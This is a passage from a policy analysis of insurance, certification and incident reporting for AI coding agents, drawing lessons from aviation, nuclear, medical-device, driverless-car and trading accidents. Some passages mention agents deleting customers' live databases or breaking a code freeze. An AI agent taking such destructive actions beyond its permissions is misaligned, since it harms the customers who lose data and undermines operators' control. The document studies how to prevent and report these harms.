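Cyber insurance has largely followed this path, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by Abraham's co-author Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. They describe insurers that rely on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company can truthfully answer that it requires a second login step and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore base their prices on revenue and industry, so better security brings little or no discount.

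The check would be worthwhile if the database were worth more. At $5 million, the same safeguard would save $50,000 a year, far more than the $3,000 cost of the check. This may be why insurers inspect large customers more closely than small ones. The check could also be worthwhile if the vendor built the safeguard into its product, because one check could then serve many customers, and three sharing the cost would be enough to break even. Sharing the cost this way is the best economic argument for certification, but the argument fails if each customer can switch the safeguard off.

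The cheapest option is for the insurer to check an applicant's answers only after a claim. If the chance of a deletion is 1% a year, a $3,000 investigation costs an average of $30 a year, and the threat of losing a $500,000 payout discourages false answers. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this practice as a cheap way to keep applicants honest. However, it doesn't help a customer who wrongly believes that the safeguard is on, who loses the database and may also lose the payout.

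### When one update hits every customer

The $10,000 expected loss works as a basis for a premium only if deletions happen independently. An insurer with 5,000 such customers, none of them using safeguards, would expect about 100 deletions a year. In roughly 19 years out of 20, there would be between 80 and 120 deletions, with claims of $40 million to $60 million. Premiums of $50 million, plus a margin, would cover them.

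Now suppose that the 2% is the chance that the vendor releases a faulty update that deletes all 5,000 databases. Each customer faces the same risk as before, and the average cost is still $50 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $2.5 billion in about one year in 50. Signing up more customers of the same vendor would make the $2.5 billion loss larger. If keeping $2.5 billion available cost the insurer 5% a year, it would have to add $25,000 to each $10,000 premium.

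*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) also finds that when agents share a base model, their risks add up instead of averaging out. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and consider this concentration the only truly new problem for insurers. They list independent losses as one of six conditions for insuring a risk. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that insurers already have mathematical tools for linked losses but lack the data to set the tools' parameters.

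A shared cause makes losses harder to insure but can make them cheaper to prevent. If the vendor released each update to 1% of its customers first and noticed the fault there, it would lose 50 databases instead of 5,000. An insurer could inspect the vendor's release process instead of 5,000 companies. Even with liability capped at $2,400 per customer, a faulty update sent to all customers at once would cost the vendor $12 million, so gradual releases would save it almost $240,000 a year on average.

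Trout, Koyejo and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from failures at model providers. This protects insurers but removes their incentive to demand gradual releases. Covering such losses up to a fixed total would preserve some of that incentive.

### Certifiers paid by the companies they certify

A certificate can spread the cost of checking a product across its buyers only if they trust it. The vendor usually chooses and pays the certifier, and buyers can't easily see how strict the test was.

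Suppose a certifier earns $50,000 a year from a vendor whose agent should fail certification. Refusing the certificate loses that fee, while granting it costs the certifier nothing unless the agent has a serious accident, the public hears of it and buyers blame the certifier. If the chance of all three is 2% a year, refusing is more profitable only if the scandal would cost the certifier more than $2.5 million in future business. Few agent accidents become public, so the real chance may be lower. Competition between certifiers can make this worse, because a vendor that fails one test can go to a certifier with an easier one.

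Higher demand for certificates does not necessarily make the tests behind them stricter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that once it is clear who bears AI losses, businesses will have a financial reason to prefer audited models. That is plausible for a business that would have to pay for an accident, but a purchasing department that only needs a document for its files will accept an easy test.

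A certifier has less incentive to be lenient if somebody other than the vendor chooses and pays it, if a second body repeats some of the tests, or if the certifier pays part of any loss. AIUC's founders use the last of these arguments to defend selling both certificates and insurance, and Trout's 2025 article supports it. But the certifier's share of the loss may be too small. In the example, wrongly certifying that a customer has the safeguard adds $5,000 a year to the insurer's expected claims, so if the certificate brings in $6,000 of extra profit, the insurer still gains by being lenient. Trout also notes that insurers in a new market sometimes charge too little to gain customers and data. Such an insurer might be lenient about certificates for the same reason.

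### Why a company would report its own accident

A report mostly benefits people other than the vendor that files it. Suppose a vendor discovers a command that gets past its safeguards. Reporting it would help rival vendors reduce the yearly chance of a deletion from 2% to 1.9% for each of their 5,000 customers, saving $2.5 million a year. The reporting vendor would receive none of those savings, and it expects the report to cost it $100,000 in lawsuits and lost sales. Without a legal duty to report, it will probably fix the fault without reporting it.

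When a vendor has a duty to report a fault, its decision depends on the penalty for hiding the fault and the chance of discovery. Suppose reporting would cost the vendor $100,000, while hiding the fault carries a 10% chance of paying that amount plus the penalty. The vendor will report only if the penalty is above $900,000, because the expected cost of hiding the fault is then more than $100,000.

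| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery if hidden | Penalty needed for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report only | $100,000 | 10% | $900,000 |
| Legal protection for reporters | $20,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Better detection | $100,000 | 50% | $100,000 |
| $500,000 fine for the accident itself | $600,000 | 10% | $5.4 million |

Protection and detection can therefore replace much of the penalty. A fine for the accident may encourage the vendor to prevent it, but also makes reporting less attractive unless the penalty for hiding the accident rises by much more. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million even for the gravest incidents, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), a later post by Schwarcz and Wolff. Fines of that size would barely be enough in the first row, and a large AI company might expect far more than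 $100,000 in lawsuits.

Insurers can make the problem worse. Schwarcz and Wolff write that the lawyers cyber insurers supply after an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the information. Keeping no record lowers the policyholder's liability without reducing the danger, and it deprives the insurer of the data that Ben-Shahar and Logue's second step requires.

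Both sides of the debate about AI insurance conclude that governments should require incident reports. Schwarcz and Wolff want this requirement early, because the United States took 20 years after California's first data breach law to pass a broad duty to report cyber incidents on critical infrastructure. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout writes that breach notification and disclosure rules led cyber insurers to focus more on preventing harm. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose mandatory reports for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for others. The agreement between the two sides is good evidence that reporting and insurance work better together.

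### Arguments about insuring AI

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) argues that vendors need insurance to win large contracts and safeguards to get insurance, so safeguards become a condition of selling. It cites Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims over its AI tools. OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. AIUC's founders are Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, who previously worked at Anthropic and METR respectively, according to Fortune (2025).

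The precedent shows that vendors will accept liability when customers demand it and rivals offer it. But many contracts still cap what the vendor owes for lost data. A bank could negotiate a cap above $400,000, which would make the safeguard in the example worth its cost to the vendor, but a company like PocketOS probably could not. AIUC's argument is therefore much stronger for large customers. Its founders also have a commercial interest in making it.

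Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may learn to predict visible accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, and that crude prices may be enough to keep insurers solvent. But they doubt that insurers can set prices that reward safety for many risks from generative AI and agents, because companies hide incidents and the technology changes before insurers can learn much from past claims. Trout replies that people can test a live AI system cheaply, whereas they could not test a nuclear meltdown. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues would use test scores as a substitute for years of claims. This is a good answer for faults in the agent, but it is less convincing for data deletions, which also depend on each customer's permissions and backups.

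*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) comes closer to what is needed by estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, where it runs and what the customer stands to lose. Trout reports that some cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers. If a host could automatically confirm, for $100 a year, that the safeguard was working, the discount in the example would make sense again. Customers would have to share this information with their insurer, and some will refuse.

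Trout's other reply is that even crude prices restrain risky activity. A $10,000 premium would stop a company from giving an agent access to live data if the access were worth only $8,000 to it. But this works only if the premium rises with the company's use of agents. A premium based on revenue or industry would be the same whether the company used no agents or 100.

Nuclear power is the favourite precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Trout's 2024 paper proposes that developers of frontier models be liable for catastrophes without proof of negligence, up to a high cap, and be legally required to insure against that liability. In the United States, one joint insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, covers nuclear plants' liability to outsiders. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums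 based on what it finds. Since it has no competitor for this cover, no rival can copy its advice or attract its customers with easier terms.

Trout also uses nuclear power to show that insurers can price a risk with few past losses. By the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one in 20,000. But one estimate is weak evidence of how well insurers would price a technology that changes every month.

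The comparison with nuclear insurance has other limits. Nuclear insurers inspect a small number of fixed plants, whereas AI agent vendors are numerous and constantly update their products. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident for insurance purposes, whereas a meltdown is easy to recognise. Nuclear insurers also worked alongside a powerful public regulator, so improvements in plant safety cannot be attributed to insurers alone.

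Trout recommends the nuclear model only for catastrophic risks at a few major developers, preferably through a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). He thinks a broad insurance requirement for routine risks would be a worse policy. The nuclear precedent therefore provides little support for requiring every coding-agent vendor to insure against ordinary deletions.

### Predictions for other industries

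If these theories are correct, the records of older industries should show certain patterns.

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Insurers reduce losses most when each policy is large, one accident could ruin them and inspectors can see the precautions | Losses fall just as much among small customers whom nobody inspects |
| Insurance that ignores precautions leaves accident rates unchanged or raises them | Accident rates fall after companies buy such insurance |
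| Companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause take more care when they must buy insurance priced by risk | Their accident rates stay the same |
| Certifiers pass more bad products when the maker chooses and pays them | Independent retests find equally many failures whoever pays |
| Protecting reporters brings in more reports, and serious accidents later become rarer | Reports increase but serious accidents do not decline |
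| Without a body that passes on warnings, the same failure recurs at other companies | Companies learn equally well from news coverage |
| After one fault causes losses at many companies, insurers limit or exclude such losses unless a pool or government shares them | Insurers keep full cover and demand better safeguards instead |

A successful reporting system increases the number of reports, so that number is a poor measure of safety. Counts of deaths, crashes and other losses that nobody can hide are a better one. Careful companies may be the most likely to buy insurance or seek a certificate, so a lower accident rate among insured or certified companies does not prove that the insurer or certifier made them safer. Comparing the same companies before and after a change in the law would be more convincing.

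## Accident histories from aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and driverless cars

Three accidents between 1974 and 1987 fit the prediction that a failure recurs when no outside body relays the first warning to others. In each case, another company or hospital had already experienced the same or a similar failure. A fourth accident, the first death caused by a self-driving test car, followed warnings inside the company that built the car. All four led to new outside controls, with mixed results.

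### Aviation: TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, strong crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced a TWA Boeing 727 to divert to Dulles, in Virginia. When the aircraft was 44 miles from Dulles, the controller cleared it to approach the runway but did not give a minimum altitude. The crew began descending to 1,800 feet, the altitude for a later part of the approach. The captain noticed that his chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for the area they were in, but decided that the clearance allowed him to go lower. The aircraft hit Mount Weather about 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

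The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the aircraft and crew and also ran air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate, found all the certificates in order. In its report, *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974), the board blamed the crew's decision to descend, which it traced to unclear air traffic procedures. Pilots had come to rely on controllers for safe altitudes, while the procedures left much of that responsibility with the pilots. Half an hour before the crash, another crew in a similar position had asked the controller for a safe altitude, received one and landed normally.

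In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, but missed the mountain and realised the error only after landing. The crew reported it through an internal programme that United had started that January with a promise not to punish pilots who used it. After calling the Dulles tower, United's investigators believed that controllers would in future wait until a flight was about 30 miles out before clearing it for this approach. They also showed the chart to several other United pilots, who all read it correctly. This was a weak test, because those pilots weren't reading the chart while flying through turbulence with a clearance that seemed to contradict it. United decided that it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent a reminder to its own crews.

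TWA's pilots never received that reminder. NASA's *ASRS*, a later account of the reporting system that grew out of the crash, treats it as the main lesson that one company had the information but no way to share it with the others. The NTSB's report supports a harsher reading, because the FAA had known about the confusion for several years and someone had described it in writing to the agency as potentially disastrous. The FAA warned its controllers in an internal notice in December 1970, but cancelled the notice six months later. Linda Connell of NASA, quoted by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, said the FAA had told United that it "didn't know what to do with the information". So besides not reaching other airlines, the warning didn't lead to action by the FAA, the one body that could have changed the procedure for everyone.

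### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. The FAA responded in the spring of 1975 with a reporting programme that it ran itself. According to AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months. Eisenbraun (1980) explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that pilots did not trust the FAA with more data because they believed it had manipulated or left out data they supplied for an earlier study of near collisions.

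The pilots' union wanted NASA to receive the reports instead of the FAA. NASA does research and cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. It began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding. In the first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards. Billings, one of the system's founders, recorded that action was under way on 70 of the 108 alerts that had drawn a response. The FAA's programme and NASA's had much the same purpose, so the contrast between them is unusually good evidence that the choice of recipient matters, although the terms of protection and the support of the pilots' organisations also changed.

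NASA first checks whether a report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA must refer it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Otherwise, an analyst may telephone the reporter for details. The analyst then returns the strip of the form that carries the name and removes anything else that could identify those involved. If the report points to a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organisation responsible but has no authority to order a repair.

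The protection for reporters is narrower than people often assume. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that the agency will not use these reports in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
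- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported it to NASA within 10 days.

The waiver does not stop an injured passenger from suing. A vendor seeking protection from its customers' lawsuits after an agent deleted their data would be asking for much more than pilots receive.

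Even this limited immunity was controversial. It was broader at first, because one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Eisenbraun describes how FAA administrator Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the waiver in 1979. He said the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but could not take another 116 because of the immunity. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

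Pilots, controllers and a congressional subcommittee objected. The subcommittee's chairman, John Burton, calculated that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. The two sides compromised, and the waiver now covers only the person who files the report. That person must prove they filed it, and repeat offenders lose the waiver.

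Reporting increased after the change. NASA had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) puts the figure at 32,000 by the late 1990s. Air traffic also grew, but the increase in reports suggests that pilots did not need blanket immunity to keep reporting, as long as they kept their anonymity and some personal protection.

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's newsletter *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The newsletter credits ASRS with contributing to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight and to the early development of collision warning systems, but states that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

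Other reforms make its effect even harder to isolate. FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974* reproduces a recommendation that controllers have a duty to warn crews. The crash also prompted calls for cockpit systems that warn of approaching terrain (Werfelman, 2024). Flight 514's altimeter alarm sounded only seven seconds before impact, and a terrain warning system might well have saved the flight even if nobody had reported the confusing clearance.

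The volume of reports can also mislead. In its first quarter, ASRS issued roughly one alert for every 11 reports. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Most reports may now describe familiar hazards, or analysts may have become more selective. Either way, a reporting system for agents would need people who can identify the few reports that require action.

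Someone must then act on the warnings. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners there but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a group formed after a near miss at the same spot in 2013 had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, and that the FAA had done neither. Aviation had solved much of the problem of collecting warnings in the fifty years since Flight 514, but the FAA failed to act on them in much the same way.

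### Nuclear power: Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. Because of a gauge reading, the operators thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they understood the fault and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was undamaged.

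Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors, but the one at Three Mile Island was running at nearly full power. The operators misread the situation in the same way. A lamp on their control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and they assumed it had closed. More than two hours passed before anyone shut the backup valve, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later studies have not established any effect on public health.

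Outside controls on nuclear plants were already stronger than those in most industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the plant and its operators, inspected them and required reports of abnormal events. Insurers covered the plant's property and its liability to the public. The NRC knew about the Davis-Besse event, and one of its inspectors had been pressing colleagues to take it seriously. But the commission concentrated on large pipe breaks and had no systematic way of learning from smaller events.

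Babcock & Wilcox also missed its chance to warn operators. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, found that a senior engineer at the company had warned 13 months before the accident that the Davis-Besse mistake could be very serious at higher power. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent no new ones by the time of the accident. An AI agent vendor that learns of a dangerous default from one customer is in the same position.

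The NRC then set up an office to analyse operating experience, and the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO collects event reports, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends out the lessons. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, also inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives hear how their plants compare with others.

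Insurance gives INPO more power. The owner of Three Mile Island had $300 million of property insurance, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. The power companies therefore created their own mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its policyholders to belong to INPO. Because the NRC requires plants to carry property insurance, a company expelled from INPO could eventually have trouble keeping its licence. The insurer also benefits from INPO's inspections, because it saves much of the cost of checking precautions itself.

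The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* how this peer pressure worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect until the NRC shut it down in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put its criticisms to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

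Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. The regulator, industry body and insurer together still did not catch every problem. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the plant postpone the relevant inspection by several weeks.

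### Medical devices: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a software-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, killing at least three of them. Leveson, whose method of analysing accidents appears earlier, investigated the case with Clark Turner, and their 1993 article is still the standard account.

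They identified two software faults. In Tyler, Texas, an operator who typed quickly could correct the treatment settings on the screen while the machine was still setting up for the earlier ones. The patient then received the wrong treatment even though the screen showed the right one. In Yakima, Washington, a counter that periodically returned to zero caused the program to skip a safety check. The older Therac-20 shared some of the software, including the first fault, but had independent hardware that blocked the beam. AECL had removed much of that hardware from the new model and relied on the software instead. Agent developers face a similar choice between telling an agent to respect a code freeze and withholding the credentials it would need to break one.

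Several outside controls existed in 1985. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed the machine onto the market because it was similar to earlier products, a process that did not require the agency to test the software. Since the end of 1984, manufacturers had been required to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Hospitals did not have to report them, although they were usually the first to see an injured patient.

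The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it, and AECL said that was impossible. Other hospitals kept using the machine without hearing about the injury. After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Tyler was injured in March 1986, AECL told the hospital it knew of no other overdoses. A second patient was fatally injured there three weeks later.

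The Tyler hospital's physicist then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the failure at will, which AECL had not managed to do. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and made AECL write a plan to correct it. The agency repeatedly sent the plan back for improvement, but the machines stayed in use, and a sixth patient received a fatal overdose in January 1987. The US and Canadian authorities asked hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machines only after this overdose. The final repairs included an independent hardware device to cut off the beam.

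When only the manufacturer had to report, reporting therefore depended on the party least willing to believe that its product was at fault. Congress's audit office found that the FDA heard of less than 1% of the deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals, according to Leveson and Turner. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the duty to report to hospitals, which must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days.

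The law seems to have had a modest effect on the flow of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers still submit about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. This figure understates hospitals' contribution, since many manufacturers' reports begin with a hospital's complaint. But when the FDA inspected a group of hospitals 25 years after the law passed, it found that some had not filed required reports.

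The law also does not require hospitals to report near misses. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago realised that a Therac-20 there had been blowing fuses when students entered unusual settings. The same software fault was the cause, but the machine's hardware protected the patient. Even now, a hospital would not have to report the blown fuses. Medicine has tried to fill this gap with voluntary systems. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes how the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, invited the ASRS team to advise it in 1997.

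### Driverless cars: Uber and Cruise

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

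Such tests were under very little outside control in Arizona. The state had invited Uber and did not require reports on how the tests were going. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, only invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety. No outside body had to examine the software, the disabled brakes or the decision to put one safety driver in each car instead of two.

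Uber had its own warnings before Herzberg's death. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, although in most of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. Five days before she died, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, emailed executives to complain about frequent collisions and poor supervision. An outside body that received such reports might have asked Uber about them.

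Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Nine months later, Uber resumed testing elsewhere with a second person back in the car and Volvo's braking system left on. The federal response did not come until June 2021, when NHTSA issued a standing order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and more advanced driver assistance. Under the first version, companies had to report serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten. A 2025 amendment extended the one-day limit to five days and exempted minor property damage.

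NHTSA publishes the data and has opened investigations based on them. But the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the data alone do not give a crash rate. Public collections of agent accidents also lack usage data, so they alone do not give an accident rate either.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA under the order left out the dragging, and so did its ten-day update. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems interrupted it,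 and nobody told them about the dragging.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine for a false report, in a deal that deferred prosecution |

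The suspension hurt Cruise more than the fines, which came to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Cruise stopped driving across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. A state can enforce honest reporting by threatening to withdraw permission to operate. Companies that sell coding agents need no such permission, so a law that copied only the crash order's reporting duty and fines would lack that threat.

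The case also shows a limit of short deadlines. NHTSA had a report within a day, but it was misleading. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency. For agents, access to the logs as well as the vendor's summary would provide a similar check.

### Design features that recur

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In eight of them, companies or the public can report incidents through channels other than an independent database. The public record of AI agent accidents depends mostly on independent databases.

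The clearest pattern is that separate reporting systems handle learning and punishment. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which cover severe harm and can lead to penalties, while bodies without enforcement powers usually run the voluntary ones, which collect near misses and promise confidentiality. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both purposes, because a promise not to punish conflicts with a duty to hold somebody accountable. Industries therefore generally need two systems if they want both.

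| Reform | Who reports | Who receives the report | Are near misses included? | Main reason to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, 1976 | Pilots, controllers and other individuals | NASA, which has no enforcement role | Yes | Anonymity and a waiver of penalties |
| INPO, 1979 | Nuclear plants | An industry body | Yes | Pressure from peers and a condition of insurance |
| Safe Medical Devices Act, 1990 | Hospitals | The manufacturer, and the FDA after a death | No | Legal duty |
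| NHTSA's order, 2021 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | The regulator | No, there must be a crash | Legal duty, with fines |

Near misses matter because they far outnumber accidents that cause major harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A reporting system limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of those incidents, as well as the United flight, the 1977 event at Davis-Besse and the blown fuses in Chicago.

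Reporting systems also often accept reports from several kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If users of agents behave similarly, they will tell the vendor or the hosting company, and the model's developer and the authorities will hear of an accident only if those companies pass the report on.

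Precise definitions also help, because companies exploit vague ones. When NHTSA's rules did not make clear which documents about vehicle defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects concerned safety. One later recalled its vehicles for a defect it had said was not a safety issue. A rule on agents that referred only to "significant" data loss would lead to similar arguments.

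Copying a successful reporting system does not guarantee participation. The Federal Railroad Administration started a confidential system modelled on ASRS and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Industry support seems to explain the difference. Pilots' and controllers' organisations had helped shape ASRS from the start and urged their members to use it. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would co-operate as readily, since these companies compete hard and already withhold much of their technical information. Unions also help run some of the FAA's other programmes, but AI companies have almost none.

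In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, and the resulting data are hard to combine. The reporting duties that could apply when an AI agent destroys data are already becoming fragmented in a similar way, across areas such as data protection law and financial regulation.

### How far the comparison holds

These accidents killed people or, in the nuclear case, frightened a large population. Agents have mostly caused losses of data, money and working time. Legislators are less likely to act on a deleted booking system than on a crashed airliner, and they could reasonably accept less expense and intrusion to prevent such a loss. An inspection regime like the NRC's would be far out of proportion for a tool that edits a hobbyist's website.

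The fastest of these reforms followed an accident that killed nobody. Power companies founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island. They had good reason to hurry, because another meltdown anywhere could have led the public and the NRC to close every plant. Rees's title refers to this shared fate. A vendor of coding agents has much less to fear from a rival's accident and may even gain customers from it. That could change if a single failure destroyed data at thousands of companies, or if large buyers began to distrust agents in general.

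A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA's ASRS protects a personal licence and has no product to sell. But an agent's vendor would be reporting on its own product, as AECL and Cruise did, and both gave misleading accounts. ASRS is therefore a better model for reporting by users and vendors' engineers than for reporting by the vendors themselves.

The choice of cases makes the reforms look more successful, because accidents that led to nothing rarely become standard examples. Flight 514 is famous partly because ASRS followed it. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-developed reporting, so their study can show which features such systems share but not how often a new system fails. The FAA's first programme and the railroad scheme are useful exceptions because both attracted few participants despite having a sensible purpose and official backing.

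Reporting systems and rules have also been slow to follow accidents. ASRS opened 16 months after the crash that prompted it. The Safe Medical Devices Act came nearly four years after the last Therac-25 overdose, and NHTSA's order came more than three years after Herzberg's death. Aircraft, reactors and radiation machines stay in use for decades, so late lessons can still protect people. A coding agent may have changed its model, tools and default permissions many times in three years. Lessons about one model's behaviour would be out of date by then, but lessons about separate databases, narrow credentials and backups would probably still apply.

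## Accident histories from software failures in banking, trading and hosting

Engineers and scripts destroyed live data, or put faulty code into live systems, long before coding agents existed. Some of the companies responsible answered to a financial regulator, and others mainly to their customers. Five cases between 2012 and 2024 show how much this difference affected the investigation, the repair and the changes at other companies.

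### Knight Capital and the rule it already had

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

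The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once activated the old function. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated Power Peg on that server, and the function kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

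Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares, and it lost more than $460 million. Its own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival, Getco, helped bail it out and merged with it the next year.

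Knight could have caught the fault earlier. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

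A rule against this kind of accident already applied. The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011, with a few months' more time for some parts. The rule requires a broker with direct access to exchanges to:

- block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits;
- block erroneous and duplicate orders;
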